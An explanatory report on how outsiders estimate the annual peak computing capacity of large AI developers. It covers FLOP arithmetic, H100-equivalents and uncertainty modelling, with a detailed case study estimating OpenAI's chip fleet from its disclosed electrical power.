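# Estimating the annual peak computing capacity of large AI developers

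## What annual peak capacity means and how it is calculated

Annual peak capacity is the number of arithmetic operations that a company's AI chips would perform in a calendar year if every working chip ran at its maximum rated speed the whole time. The companies that train the largest AI models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, rarely publish how many chips they can use. Outsiders therefore estimate the number of chips from chip sales, electrical power, spending and data-centre records, then convert it into operations. Real fleets never reach their peak, so the figure is an upper limit, useful mainly for comparing fleets made of very different chips.

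Several groups use these estimates. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, mention governments assessing their country's competitiveness in AI and planners anticipating demand on the electrical grid. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on the AI industry, publishes the estimates in *AI Chip Users* (2026). Its interest is in AI progress itself, because computing power for training and research is crucial to making better systems. Forecasters use such numbers as a starting point. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projects them forward for the AI 2027 scenario, a detailed story of very fast AI progress, to estimate how large a training run the leading company could carry out and how many copies of a model it could run at once.

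### From one chip to a year of computing

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and the total computation over a period is measured in FLOP. The two are easy to confuse because chip makers write speeds as "TFLOPS" and "PFLOPS" (10¹² and 10¹⁵ operations per second), where the "S" stands for "per second".

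Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. An accelerator is a chip with many small circuits that do these multiplications in parallel. The relevant accelerators here are NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. An accelerator's peak performance is calculated from its design by multiplying the number of circuits by the operations each completes per clock cycle and by the number of cycles per second. The chip would reach this peak if data always arrived on time, which doesn't happen in practice.

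For a whole fleet the formula is

annual peak capacity = Σ (Nᵢ × Pᵢ × Tᵢ)

where the sum runs over the types of chip, Nᵢ is the number of chips of type i, Pᵢ is the peak speed of one such chip in FLOP/s, and Tᵢ is the number of seconds for which those chips were in operation that year.

Take a single H100, the NVIDIA GPU that has become the industry's yardstick. In 8-bit arithmetic it has a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second, and a year of 365 days has 31,536,000 seconds:

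1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 3.1536 × 10⁷ s ≈ 6.24 × 10²² FLOP

In 16-bit arithmetic the chip runs at half the speed, so the year's total is about 3.12 × 10²² FLOP. The peak for a data centre is the peak for one chip multiplied by the number of chips. For Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Pilz and colleagues list 200,000 chips of the H100 generation and a 16-bit performance of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the 16-bit peak of one H100. A full year at that speed would come to about 6.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

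Multiplying peak capacity by utilisation gives delivered FLOP, the arithmetic that the fleet actually performs. Dean assumes a utilisation of 40%, at which one H100 would deliver about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP a year in 8-bit arithmetic. A utilisation figure from a training run covers only the hours of that run. A figure for a fleet also has to account for idle hours, so it is the share of time the chips are busy multiplied by the share of peak they reach while busy. The fleet sizes in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) include rented chips in full even when they are idle.

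### Adding up a fleet that grows

This calculation is simple when the fleet stays the same size. If a company instead grows from 100,000 H100s at the start of the year to 400,000 at the end, multiplying the December fleet's peak FLOP per second by the seconds in a year gives the year-end rate, 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. This overstates the year's capacity because it counts chips added during the year as if the company had them all year. The calculation should use the average fleet size, which depends on when the chips were added.

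If the fleet grows exponentially, by the same percentage every week, its size at time t (in years, running from 0 to 1) is

N(t) = N₀ × e^(gt), with g = ln(N₁ ÷ N₀)

where N₀ is the fleet at the start and N₁ the fleet at the end. The average is the area under this curve:

∫₀¹ N₀ e^(gt) dt = N₀ × (e^g − 1) ÷ g = (N₁ − N₀) ÷ ln(N₁ ÷ N₀)

The last step holds because N₀ × e^g equals N₁. In the example, the average fleet is 300,000 ÷ ln 4 = 300,000 ÷ 1.386, or about 216,000 chips, which is 54% of the December fleet. Annual peak capacity is therefore 1.35 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Applying the year-end rate to the whole year would overstate it by 85%.

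A company that added the same number of chips every month would follow a straight line instead, with an average of 250,000 chips (62.5% of the December fleet) and a capacity of 1.56 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The exponential path gives less because more of the chips arrive late. The gap between the two paths widens as growth speeds up:

| Growth over the year | Average fleet as a share of the year-end fleet, exponential | The same, straight line |
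|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 72% | 75% |
| 3-fold | 61% | 67% |
| 4-fold | 54% | 62.5% |
| 10-fold | 39% | 55% |

Neither curve quite fits a company whose chips arrive in large batches as new buildings open. If all 300,000 new chips start running on 1 October, the average fleet for the year is about 176,000. If they start on 1 April, it is about 326,000. The two year-end counts are the same in both cases, but annual capacity differs by a factor of almost two. An estimator who knows the opening dates can get a better figure by adding up the capacity for each period between openings instead of using a curve.

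### Number formats and sparse ratings

P in the formula comes from a specification sheet, but a modern accelerator has many peak speeds, one for each format in which it can store numbers. Shorter formats allow higher speeds. For most of the past decade, developers trained their models in 32-bit and then 16-bit formats (FP16 and BF16), and some of the work has since moved to 8 bits. The H100 introduced hardware for FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format with two variants (NVIDIA, 2022). E4M3 uses four bits for the exponent and three for the digits, while E5M2 uses five and two, so it covers a wider range of sizes with less precision. Both variants halve the storage per number and double the speed relative to 16-bit formats. INT8 also uses eight bits, but for whole numbers.

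Comparing peak figures across number formats can easily mislead. At launch, NVIDIA said the H100 had about six times the peak throughput of its predecessor, the A100. That gain is the product of four factors: 22% more processing blocks, twice the speed per block, a clock about 1.3 times as fast, and a further doubling from the switch to 8-bit arithmetic (FP8). With both chips in 16-bit arithmetic, the gain is 3.2-fold. The difference in formats is even larger between AI chips and traditional scientific supercomputers, which are rated in 64-bit arithmetic. As Data Center Dynamics points out in *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood*, a machine rated at 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic is more powerful than one rated at 100 petaflops in FP8. The H100's peak in 64-bit arithmetic is 67 trillion operations per second, about a thirtieth of its 8-bit peak.

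Chipmakers also often advertise "sparse" speeds, which some chips can reach by skipping multiplications by zero if a developer arranges a network so that zeros fall in a regular pattern among its numbers. NVIDIA's product page lists the H100 at 3,958 TFLOPS in FP8 and 1,979 in 16-bit formats. According to a footnote on NVIDIA's datasheet for the chip, these figures include sparsity, and the speeds without it are half as high. This makes 1,979 both the sparse 16-bit rating and the dense (ordinary) 8-bit rating of the same chip, so a reader who sees the figure unlabeled can be off by a factor of two. Pilz and colleagues and Epoch AI both count dense operations only.

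Ratings for newer products can also be misread. NVIDIA's GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs and is rated at 720 PFLOPS in FP8, or 10 PFLOPS per GPU. That rating again assumes sparsity, so the dense figure is 5 PFLOPS per GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra* lists the same 5 PFLOPS for the B200, a GPU of the same generation. NVIDIA also sells a "superchip" that contains two of the rack's GPUs and is rated at 20 PFLOPS with sparsity. An estimator who mistook the superchip for a single GPU and its sparse rating for a dense one would overstate capacity fourfold.

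Halving the sparse figure does not always give the dense one. For Trainium2, two sources from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, agree on the dense figure but not the sparse one. The launch announcement gives 1.3 PFLOPS dense and 5.2 PFLOPS sparse in FP8, a ratio of four, whereas *Trainium2 Architecture* lists 1,299 TFLOPS dense and 2,563 TFLOPS sparse, a ratio of about two.

### The H100-equivalent

Because fleets mix several kinds of chip, most estimates are given in H100-equivalents (H100e), the fleet's peak performance divided by that of one H100. Epoch AI uses each chip's dense 8-bit peak (FP8 or INT8), or its 16-bit peak if it doesn't support 8-bit arithmetic. A million chips, each 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100e. Multiplying a fleet's average size over a year, in H100e, by 6.24 × 10²² gives its peak capacity for that year in 8-bit operations.

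The table below applies the definition to the manufacturers' dense ratings. The TPU figures come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* and *TPU v4*, and the Trainium3 figures come from AWS.

| Chip | 8-bit peak, TFLOP/s | 16-bit peak, TFLOP/s | H100e at 8 bits | H100e at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 624 | 312 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| NVIDIA H100 (SXM) | 1,979 | 989 | 1 | 1 |
| NVIDIA GB200, per GPU | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
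| Google TPU v4 | 275 | 275 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Google TPU v5p | 459 (or 918) | 459 | 0.23 (or 0.46) | 0.46 |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 4,614 | 2,307 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,299 | 667 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,517 | 671 | 1.27 | 0.68 |

A chip's H100e value depends on the number format used, unless the chip, like the H100, is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Trainium3 is 27% faster than an H100 at 8 bits but about a third slower at 16. The TPU v4 is no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so its H100e value is half as large when measured at 8 bits. Measuring at 8 bits therefore makes a fleet of older TPUs look smaller relative to a fleet of NVIDIA chips than measuring at 16 bits would.

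Specifying "8-bit" is not enough to determine a chip's peak rate, because FP8 and INT8 rates can differ. NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 of its newer GB300 GPUs at 720 PFLOPS in FP8 but only 24 in INT8. For the TPU v5p, Google lists 459 TFLOPS in FP8, the same as in 16-bit arithmetic, while StorageReview's *Google Ironwood TPU* gives 918 for 8-bit work. The chip probably runs INT8 at twice its 16-bit speed but does not speed up FP8. If so, the higher figure would count under Epoch AI's definition. The v5p ranks above the A100 at 16 bits, but at 8 bits it does so only with the 918 figure.

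The H100 used as the unit of measurement is the SXM version, which sits on a server board. NVIDIA also sells a PCIe card under the same name, with a dense 8-bit peak of 1,513 TFLOPS, or 0.76 H100e, so any count of H100s needs to specify the version.

Dean calculates H100 equivalents (H100e) using Total Processing Performance, a measure used in US export controls that multiplies a chip's speed in TFLOPS by the number of bits in the format. An H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8, or 989 × 16). This method gives more weight than Epoch AI's to chips that run no faster at 8 bits than at 16. A TPU v4 scores 275 × 16 = 4,400 at 16 bits, which is 0.28 of an H100, twice its value on Epoch AI's scale. Two H100e estimates for a Google fleet can therefore differ even when they agree on the number and type of chips.

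As a company moves to newer chips, its capacity in H100e also grows faster than its chip count. If it starts the year with 100,000 H100s and adds 100,000 GB200 GPUs, its chip count doubles while its capacity rises from 100,000 to 353,000 H100e. The averaging formula has to be applied to the H100e figures, and it gives about 201,000 H100e if growth is exponential.

### What the unit leaves out

An H100-equivalent measures how fast a chip can multiply. It does not measure how much data the chip's memory holds, how fast data moves from memory to the multiplying circuits, how fast chips exchange results, or how reliably the software works. Epoch AI calls the conversions approximate because of differences in memory capacity, memory bandwidth and software stability. It considers the conversions most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

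The unit is least suited to inference, the running of a trained model to answer users. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again for each piece, so the multiplying circuits are often idle until the data arrives. Memory bandwidth is a better measure for this work, and it ranks chips differently. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second and Trainium2 reads 2.9, so a Trainium2 has 0.87 of an H100's bandwidth, compared with 0.66 of its 8-bit arithmetic performance. The two measures differ more for Google's older chips. A TPU v5p has 0.83 of an H100's bandwidth, and a TPU v4 has 0.36. The measures nearly agree for the newest generation, in which a GB200 GPU has about 2.4 times an H100's bandwidth and an Ironwood TPU has 2.2 times. Dean accepts processing performance as a proxy for inference in most of his forecast but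 uses memory bandwidth to calculate how many AI researchers a company could run.

Networking matters most for large training runs, in which thousands of chips work on one model and must constantly share intermediate results. Link speeds per chip are fairly similar: 900 gigabytes per second for the H100, 1,280 for Trainium2, 1,200 for Ironwood and 1,800 for the GB200. The number of chips that the fast links connect varies much more, from up to eight GPUs in a standard H100 server to 72 in a GB200 rack and up to 9,216 chips in an Ironwood pod. The unit also doesn't reflect where the chips are. A developer with a million H100e on one campus has the same annual peak capacity as a developer with a million H100e in twenty rented buildings, though some training runs would be much harder for the second developer.

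### Which chips belong in the sum

The remaining decision is which chips to count. The owned fleet is the chips a company has bought, the operational fleet is those that are installed and running, and the available fleet is those a particular developer may use. Estimates based on chip sales give the owned fleet. The deployment lag is the time between a chip's sale and its first use, while it sits in storage or waits for installation. When a fleet is growing fast, even a short lag makes the operational fleet much smaller than the owned fleet. If the stock of purchased chips quadruples every year, a lag of one quarter means that only 4^(−¼), or 71%, of the purchased chips are running at any moment.

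The capacity available to a developer can be smaller still than the capacity in operation. For Google at the end of 2025, Epoch AI's median estimates are 4.98 million H100e owned, 3.42 million in operation, and 1.58 million available to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. The rest of the operating capacity serves Google's other products or outside customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have more capacity available than they own, because they own almost none and rent nearly all of it from cloud companies. Chips that Amazon owns and Anthropic rents count toward both Amazon's owned fleet and Anthropic's available fleet, so adding owners' and users' totals together counts them twice. Dean keeps separate lists of owners and end-users to avoid this double counting.

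It is not always clear which chips belong to the available fleet. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, on chips that the developer may be unable to redirect to research. Epoch AI thinks that including or excluding these chips can change its estimates for the two developers by around 10–25%. Still, for a developer's annual capacity, the right N is the available fleet, with each chip counted from the day it starts to work.

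### From uncertain inputs to a 90% interval

Most inputs to these estimates are uncertain, and several are multiplied together. Suppose an estimator puts a developer's electrical power at 1,000 megawatts (90% interval: 800 to 1,250) and its fleet's efficiency at 900 H100e per megawatt (90% interval: 720 to 1,125). The central estimate is 900,000 H100e. How wide should the interval around it be?

Multiplying the two low values together and the two high values together gives a range of 576,000 to 1,406,000. This is too wide for a 90% interval, because the true value would be near either end only if both inputs were unusually low or both were unusually high. If the errors in the two inputs are independent, the range covers about 98% of the probability.

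In a Monte Carlo model, the estimator assigns each uncertain input a probability distribution. A computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the whole calculation and records the result, then repeats this thousands of times with new draws. The median is the middle result, and the 5th and 95th percentiles mark the ends of the 90% interval. Epoch AI produces its published ranges this way. For the example, the interval would be roughly 656,000 to 1,234,000 H100e.

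Epoch AI gives most of its inputs a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This makes multiplication simple because the product of independent lognormal quantities is also lognormal. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a sum of independent bell curves is another bell curve. The interval in the example can therefore be checked by hand. Each input has an error factor of 1.25 in either direction, and ln 1.25 = 0.223. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.223 × √2 = 0.316, and e^0.316 is 1.37. Dividing and multiplying 900,000 by 1.37 reproduces the interval.

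Lognormal quantities can't be negative, which makes sense for chips, megawatts and dollars. Lognormal distributions also treat errors as ratios, which is usually how estimators think about their uncertainty. If the median is one million, the true value is as likely to be below half a million as above two million. The two ends of a 90% interval determine the whole distribution, and the median is the square root of their product (for 800 and 1,250, exactly 1,000). The upper tail is longer than the lower one, so published intervals extend further above the median than below it.

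When that distribution doesn't fit, Epoch AI uses others. It models rounding error with a triangular distribution. For a company statement with two possible meanings, it uses a mixture in which 90% of the draws follow the likelier reading and 10% follow the other. It also clips shares to keep them below 100%. No simple formula combines all of these, so Epoch AI uses simulation. The medians in the published calculations don't quite add up, because the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians.

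The assumption that the inputs are independent is more questionable than the shape of the curves. If one mistaken belief about a company pushes both inputs in the same direction, the errors reinforce each other. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval in the example widens to about 611,000–1,325,000, and with perfect correlation it becomes the 576,000–1,406,000 of the crude method. Epoch AI builds a correlation of 0.5 into some pairs of inputs, treats others as independent for simplicity, and acknowledges that some guesswork goes into the ranges. A simulation carries those judgements through the arithmetic consistently but can't improve them. Any input entered as a fixed number, such as the decision to count in 8-bit operations, adds nothing to the width of the interval, even if it is debatable.

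Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals also apply to the fleet on a particular date, but calculating a year's capacity from two year-end fleets requires an assumption about how the fleet grew between them. If the fleet quadrupled over the year, assuming linear growth gives 16% more capacity than assuming exponential growth, even if both year-end figures are exact.

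## OpenAI and Microsoft: from disclosed electrical power to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five developers to have published its own capacity for several years in a row, and it gave the figures in gigawatts of electrical power rather than chips. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Sarah Friar (2026), the company's chief financial officer, put OpenAI's compute at 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Dividing these figures by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips, but we first have to determine what the gigawatts measure and which chips they powered.

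### What the gigawatts measure

Friar doesn't state whether the figures are yearly averages or year-end values, but it is fairly safe to read them as year-end values. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's own chart and describes the values as "ending GW", with the last one marked "2025E". The revenue figures that Friar sets beside the gigawatts are annualised run rates, so they also describe a moment. The "E" presumably stands for "estimated". OpenAI may have drawn the chart before the year was over, in which case 1.9 GW is partly a forecast.

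The figures are OpenAI's own, from an essay arguing that its revenue follows its compute. They are also rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW. The rounding hardly matters for 2025, but the 0.2 GW for 2023 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, so Friar's 9.5-fold growth over two years could be between about 7-fold and 13-fold. Epoch AI measured the bars in the chart for more precise values, but their heights matched the rounded labels.

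It is harder to tell which electricity OpenAI counted. A data centre's IT power is the part that goes to servers, network switches and storage, and estimators usually state it as the peak that this equipment can draw. The rest runs the cooling and other building systems or is lost on the way to the servers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total power to IT power, so a site with 1,000 megawatts (MW) of IT power and a PUE of 1.3 needs 1,300 MW in all.

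Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI's figures are for IT power and a 10% chance that they are for total power. If they are for total power, Epoch AI divides them by a PUE between 1.1 and 1.7. A PUE of 1.37, in the middle of that range, would reduce the 1.9 GW to 1.39 GW of IT power.

The paper favours IT power because technology companies quote it more often, and because treating the disclosed figure as total facility power gives a "surprisingly low" fleet of just over a million H100e at the end of 2025. The second reason is weaker than it looks, since the fleet falls to about a million only if the PUE is near 1.7. At a PUE of 1.37, the fleet would be about 1.27 million, which is low but not implausible.

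### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI starts from 1,900 MW, adds or subtracts up to 50 MW for rounding, and applies the 90/10 split between IT and total power. It then multiplies by a factor of 0.90 to 1.20, with a median of 1.04, to allow for other errors in OpenAI's number. The resulting estimate of IT power has a median of 1,950 MW and a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

The next step is to estimate the power that each chip accounts for, which is well above what the chip itself draws. Epoch AI divides the power of a common server by the number of GPUs inside. An eight-GPU H100 server draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 per GPU. Epoch AI then multiplies this by an overhead factor for the IT equipment outside the servers, which has a median of 1.14 and a 90% interval of 1.00 to 1.35. The table applies the median to each chip in the model and divides the chip's H100e value by the resulting watts.

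| Chip | Server power per GPU, W | IT power per GPU, W | H100e per GPU | H100e per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 812.5 | 926 | 0.32 | 340 |
| H100 and H200 | 1,275 | 1,454 | 1 | 688 |
| GB200 | 1,833 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 1,209 |
| GB300 | 1,944 | 2,216 | 2.53 | 1,140 |

Site estimates from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, allow a rough check. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) describes a type of Microsoft building with about 300 MW of power and more than 150,000 GB200s. That is at most 2,000 watts per GPU, or 2,320 including the 48 MW building next to it for ordinary processors and storage. Epoch AI's figure of 2,090 falls between the two. SemiAnalysis also estimates that an older site in Iowa has 25,000 A100s on about 19 MW, or 760 watts each, which is 18% below the value in the table. A100s are now a small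 part of the fleet, so that gap has little effect.

A megawatt supports about 1.8 times as much computing with GB200s as with H100s, so OpenAI's computing capacity depends on its mix of chips, which it hasn't published. Epoch AI assumes that the mix OpenAI added each year resembled NVIDIA's overall sales that year, excluding chips made for China. Epoch AI also assumes that OpenAI keeps its old chips as it adds new ones, because OpenAI reportedly rents on long contracts.

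Epoch AI illustrates the division with round numbers. Suppose NVIDIA sold a million H100s needing 1,500 watts each and a million A100s needing 1,000 watts each. The H100s account for 60% of the power. If OpenAI added 100 MW that year, 60 MW went to H100s and 40 MW to A100s, which makes 40,000 of each. OpenAI's new chips thus come in the same proportions as NVIDIA's sales, and the calculation reduces to one line:

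H100e added = ΔP × Σ(mᵢ × hᵢ) ÷ Σ(mᵢ × wᵢ)

Here ΔP is the added IT power in watts, mᵢ is the number of chips of type i that NVIDIA sold in the matching period, hᵢ is the H100e value of one such chip, and wᵢ is its IT power. In the example, the 80,000 chips come to about 52,600 H100e.

Because of the deployment lag, the matching period starts and ends earlier than the calendar year. Epoch AI sets the lag at half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one quarter. At the median, the chips OpenAI added in 2025 are those NVIDIA sold from October 2024 to September 2025. NVIDIA began selling its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, around the end of 2024. With a lag of two quarters, half of the matching period falls before that date, and more of OpenAI's new chips belong to the older Hopper generation (H100 and H200). Uncertainty about the lag alone makes the estimate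 of computing power per megawatt range from 17% below to 16% above its central value.

In the model, OpenAI's fleet has about 1.48 Hopper GPUs for every Blackwell GPU at the end of 2025. If those were the only chips, 1,950 MW would power about 680,000 Hoppers and 460,000 Blackwells, or 1.84 million H100e. The published median is lower, at 1.74 million H100e (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), mainly because the fleet still contains A100s, which deliver half as much computing capacity per megawatt as H100s.

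OpenAI's additions in 2025 may have included a larger share of Blackwells than NVIDIA's sales did. Ontiveros and colleagues report that most buyers of computing they talk to want ordinary eight-GPU servers and rarely ask for GB200s, while Microsoft has put great effort into GB200 and GB300 racks for its largest customers, meaning OpenAI. The error from using NVIDIA's sales mix for OpenAI is limited, however. If all 1,300 MW that OpenAI added in 2025 had gone to GB200s, its fleet would have reached just under 2 million H100e, compared with about 1.3 million if it had all gone to Hoppers.

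The other assumption about chips is that they all came from NVIDIA. OpenAI has signed deals for AMD's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and a chip of its own design, but Epoch AI assumes that none of these reached a significant scale in 2025. That assumption will be harder to make for later years. In August 2026, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) announced the first measured results from OpenAI's own inference chip, Jalapeño, and listed AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras among the company's partners.

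The interval extends further below the median of 1.74 million than above it. Its upper end is 1.26 times the median, and the median is 1.39 times its lower end. Rounding contributes almost nothing to this asymmetry, most of which comes from the 10% chance that OpenAI meant total power, since that can only make the fleet smaller.

### The result in FLOP

Epoch AI applies the same conversion to the earlier dates and estimates 384,000 H100e at the end of 2024, with a 90% interval of 276,000 to 485,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives 386,000 for the same date and 103,000 for the end of 2023. The difference between the two 2024 estimates is small enough to come from separate runs of the simulation. The table converts these medians to 8-bit operations, assuming exponential growth within each year.

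| Year | Power at year-end, GW | H100e at year-end | Year-end rate, FLOP per year | Annual peak capacity, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 384,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 5.6 × 10²⁸ |

In 2025, OpenAI's electrical power grew 3.2-fold while its computing capacity, measured in H100e, grew 4.5-fold, because the newer chips provided more computing per megawatt. Each megawatt that OpenAI added in 2024 provided about 700 H100e, close to the value for H100s alone, and each megawatt added in 2025 provided about 1,050.

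The year-end rate for 2025 is almost twice the annual capacity because the fleet averaged only about 898,000 H100e over the year, assuming exponential growth. In 16-bit arithmetic, the annual capacity is half as large, 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. According to figures that Epoch AI cites, OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, so each would have had a peak of about 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic.

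The annual figure ranges from 4.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP, using the low ends of both year-end fleet intervals, to 7.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, using the high ends. The ends are paired this way because most of the uncertain inputs, such as what the gigawatt figures refer to, would shift both fleet estimates in the same direction.

That range still assumes steady exponential growth, but much of the 2025 capacity seems to have come late. Overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months early in the year. Ontiveros and colleagues note that Oracle's site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, began operating only in September. If OpenAI's fleet doubled in the last quarter alone, the annual capacity falls to about 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with both year-end counts unchanged. Linear growth gives 6.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but it would require more chips in the first half of the year, which fits the evidence less well.

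### A check against cloud spending

Epoch AI also estimates the size of the same fleet from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It uses these totals to estimate the rate of spending at the end of each year, then divides that rate by the price of renting a chip. The result for the end of 2025 is 1.64 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. This is 6% below the estimate from power.

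An error in watts per chip would not normally come with a matching error in rental prices, so the agreement between the two estimates is decent evidence against a large error, such as the true fleet being half a million or four million chips. It can't confirm the estimate to within 6%, because the upper end of the spending interval is more than twice the lower end, and the medians of two intervals that wide can be close by chance.

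This seems to have been partly luck, judging by the figures for a year earlier. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e (297,000 to 773,000), about a third more than the power method. The intervals overlap, but the estimates of fleet growth in 2025 differ, at 3.2-fold with the spending method and 4.5-fold with the power method. The spending method gives a smaller fleet at the end of 2025 but a larger capacity for the year, 6.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because its estimate of the fleet at the start of the year is larger.

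We also can't tell from spending whether OpenAI meant IT power or total power, because the total-power reading, with a PUE of 1.37, gives 1.27 million H100e, which is inside the spending interval. The comparison may also be circular. Epoch AI calls the total-power result surprisingly low but doesn't say what it compared the result with. If it used the spending estimate, then it chose the power model partly on the basis of that estimate, and the agreement between the two is not independent evidence for the model.

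Epoch AI reasonably prefers the power method because OpenAI published its power for the dates in question, while an estimate from annual spending depends on a guess about how fast the bills were growing in December.

In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, NVIDIA wrote that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from NVIDIA's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which OpenAI's 1.74 million would be about 13%. "Meaningful" is consistent with that share but too vague to test it.

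### Why Microsoft and OpenAI are two fleets

When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, OpenAI rented only from Microsoft, so there was little need to separate the two companies' chips carefully. Ontiveros and colleagues describe how that changed. Microsoft trained GPT-3.5 with OpenAI in two halls of the Iowa building that housed its 25,000 A100s. It then expanded a cluster in Arizona, one building at a time, to about 130,000 GPUs in 2025. Far larger sites followed in Wisconsin and Georgia. But in mid-2024 Microsoft stopped signing new data-centre leases and slowed its own construction, pausing more than 3.5 GW of capacity that it would otherwise have finished by 2028.

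OpenAI turned to other providers. Oracle broke ground in Abilene in May 2024 and was running workloads there 16 months later, while the first phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site was still not operating more than two years after construction began. Ontiveros and colleagues attribute the shift both to Microsoft's slow execution and to a deliberate choice by Microsoft, because OpenAI would have accounted for nearly half the revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, at lower margins than Microsoft was used to. By 2026 OpenAI's main providers were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs.

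Microsoft owns some of its chips and rents others. CoreWeave's largest customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and 45% in the first quarter of 2026. The second-largest customer in that quarter, almost certainly OpenAI, accounted for 20%. CoreWeave therefore owns some chips that OpenAI rents directly and others that Microsoft rents and can pass on to its own customers.

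| Chips | Owner | Who uses them | In OpenAI's 1.9 GW? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's cluster in Arizona | Microsoft | OpenAI | Yes |
| Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | Yes |
| CoreWeave chips rented by Microsoft | CoreWeave | Microsoft and its customers | Only those that OpenAI uses |
| Azure's service selling access to OpenAI's models | Mostly Microsoft | Microsoft's customers | Probably not |

In Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership, Microsoft's total includes the chips it rents to OpenAI but not those OpenAI rents from Oracle. It also includes chips for Microsoft's other cloud customers, its own AI laboratory and its own products. Epoch AI says the relative size of these three uses is quite unclear for the big cloud companies in general. Adding Microsoft's total to OpenAI's would count the chips OpenAI rents from Microsoft twice, and nobody has published how many there are. Even a corrected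 sum would be of little use for estimating either company's capacity, since OpenAI doesn't control the rest of Microsoft's chips and Microsoft doesn't control Oracle's.

The chips behind the Azure service in the last row of the table are the hardest to classify. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's gigawatt figures probably exclude them, and its high estimate for them is about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. In May, it had treated 25% as the likely size and 50% as the upper limit. Adding 25% would raise the fleet at the end of 2025 to about 2.2 million H100e. If the proportion held all year, it would also raise the annual capacity to 7.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the gigawatt figures already include the service, OpenAI's own fleet was smaller than 1.74 million H100e. The published interval has no separate allowance for either case.

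There was some reason to count these chips in 2025, but there is very little from April 2026 onwards. Like OpenAI's own inference chips, they are used to earn money from OpenAI's models. However, OpenAI earned much less from them. Before 2026 it booked only 20% of the revenue and paid nothing for the computing, and it may not have been able to move the chips to research. In April 2026 the two companies renegotiated, and OpenAI stopped receiving any share of the revenue from Microsoft's service.

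### Contracted and running capacity

In April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it had passed its 2029 goal of "securing" 10 GW of AI infrastructure in the United States, adding more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. This looks like a fivefold expansion in four months from the 1.9 GW at the end of December.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) describes the 10 GW as signed agreements, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* attributes 2 of the most recent 3 GW to a deal with Amazon. At the same ratio of chips to power as the fleet at the end of 2025, 10 GW would power about 9 million H100e, or roughly two thirds of everything NVIDIA had sold by then. Twelve days before the announcement, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) had counted 0.6 GW in operation at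 the US sites of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. All of it was in Abilene, and six other sites were under construction.

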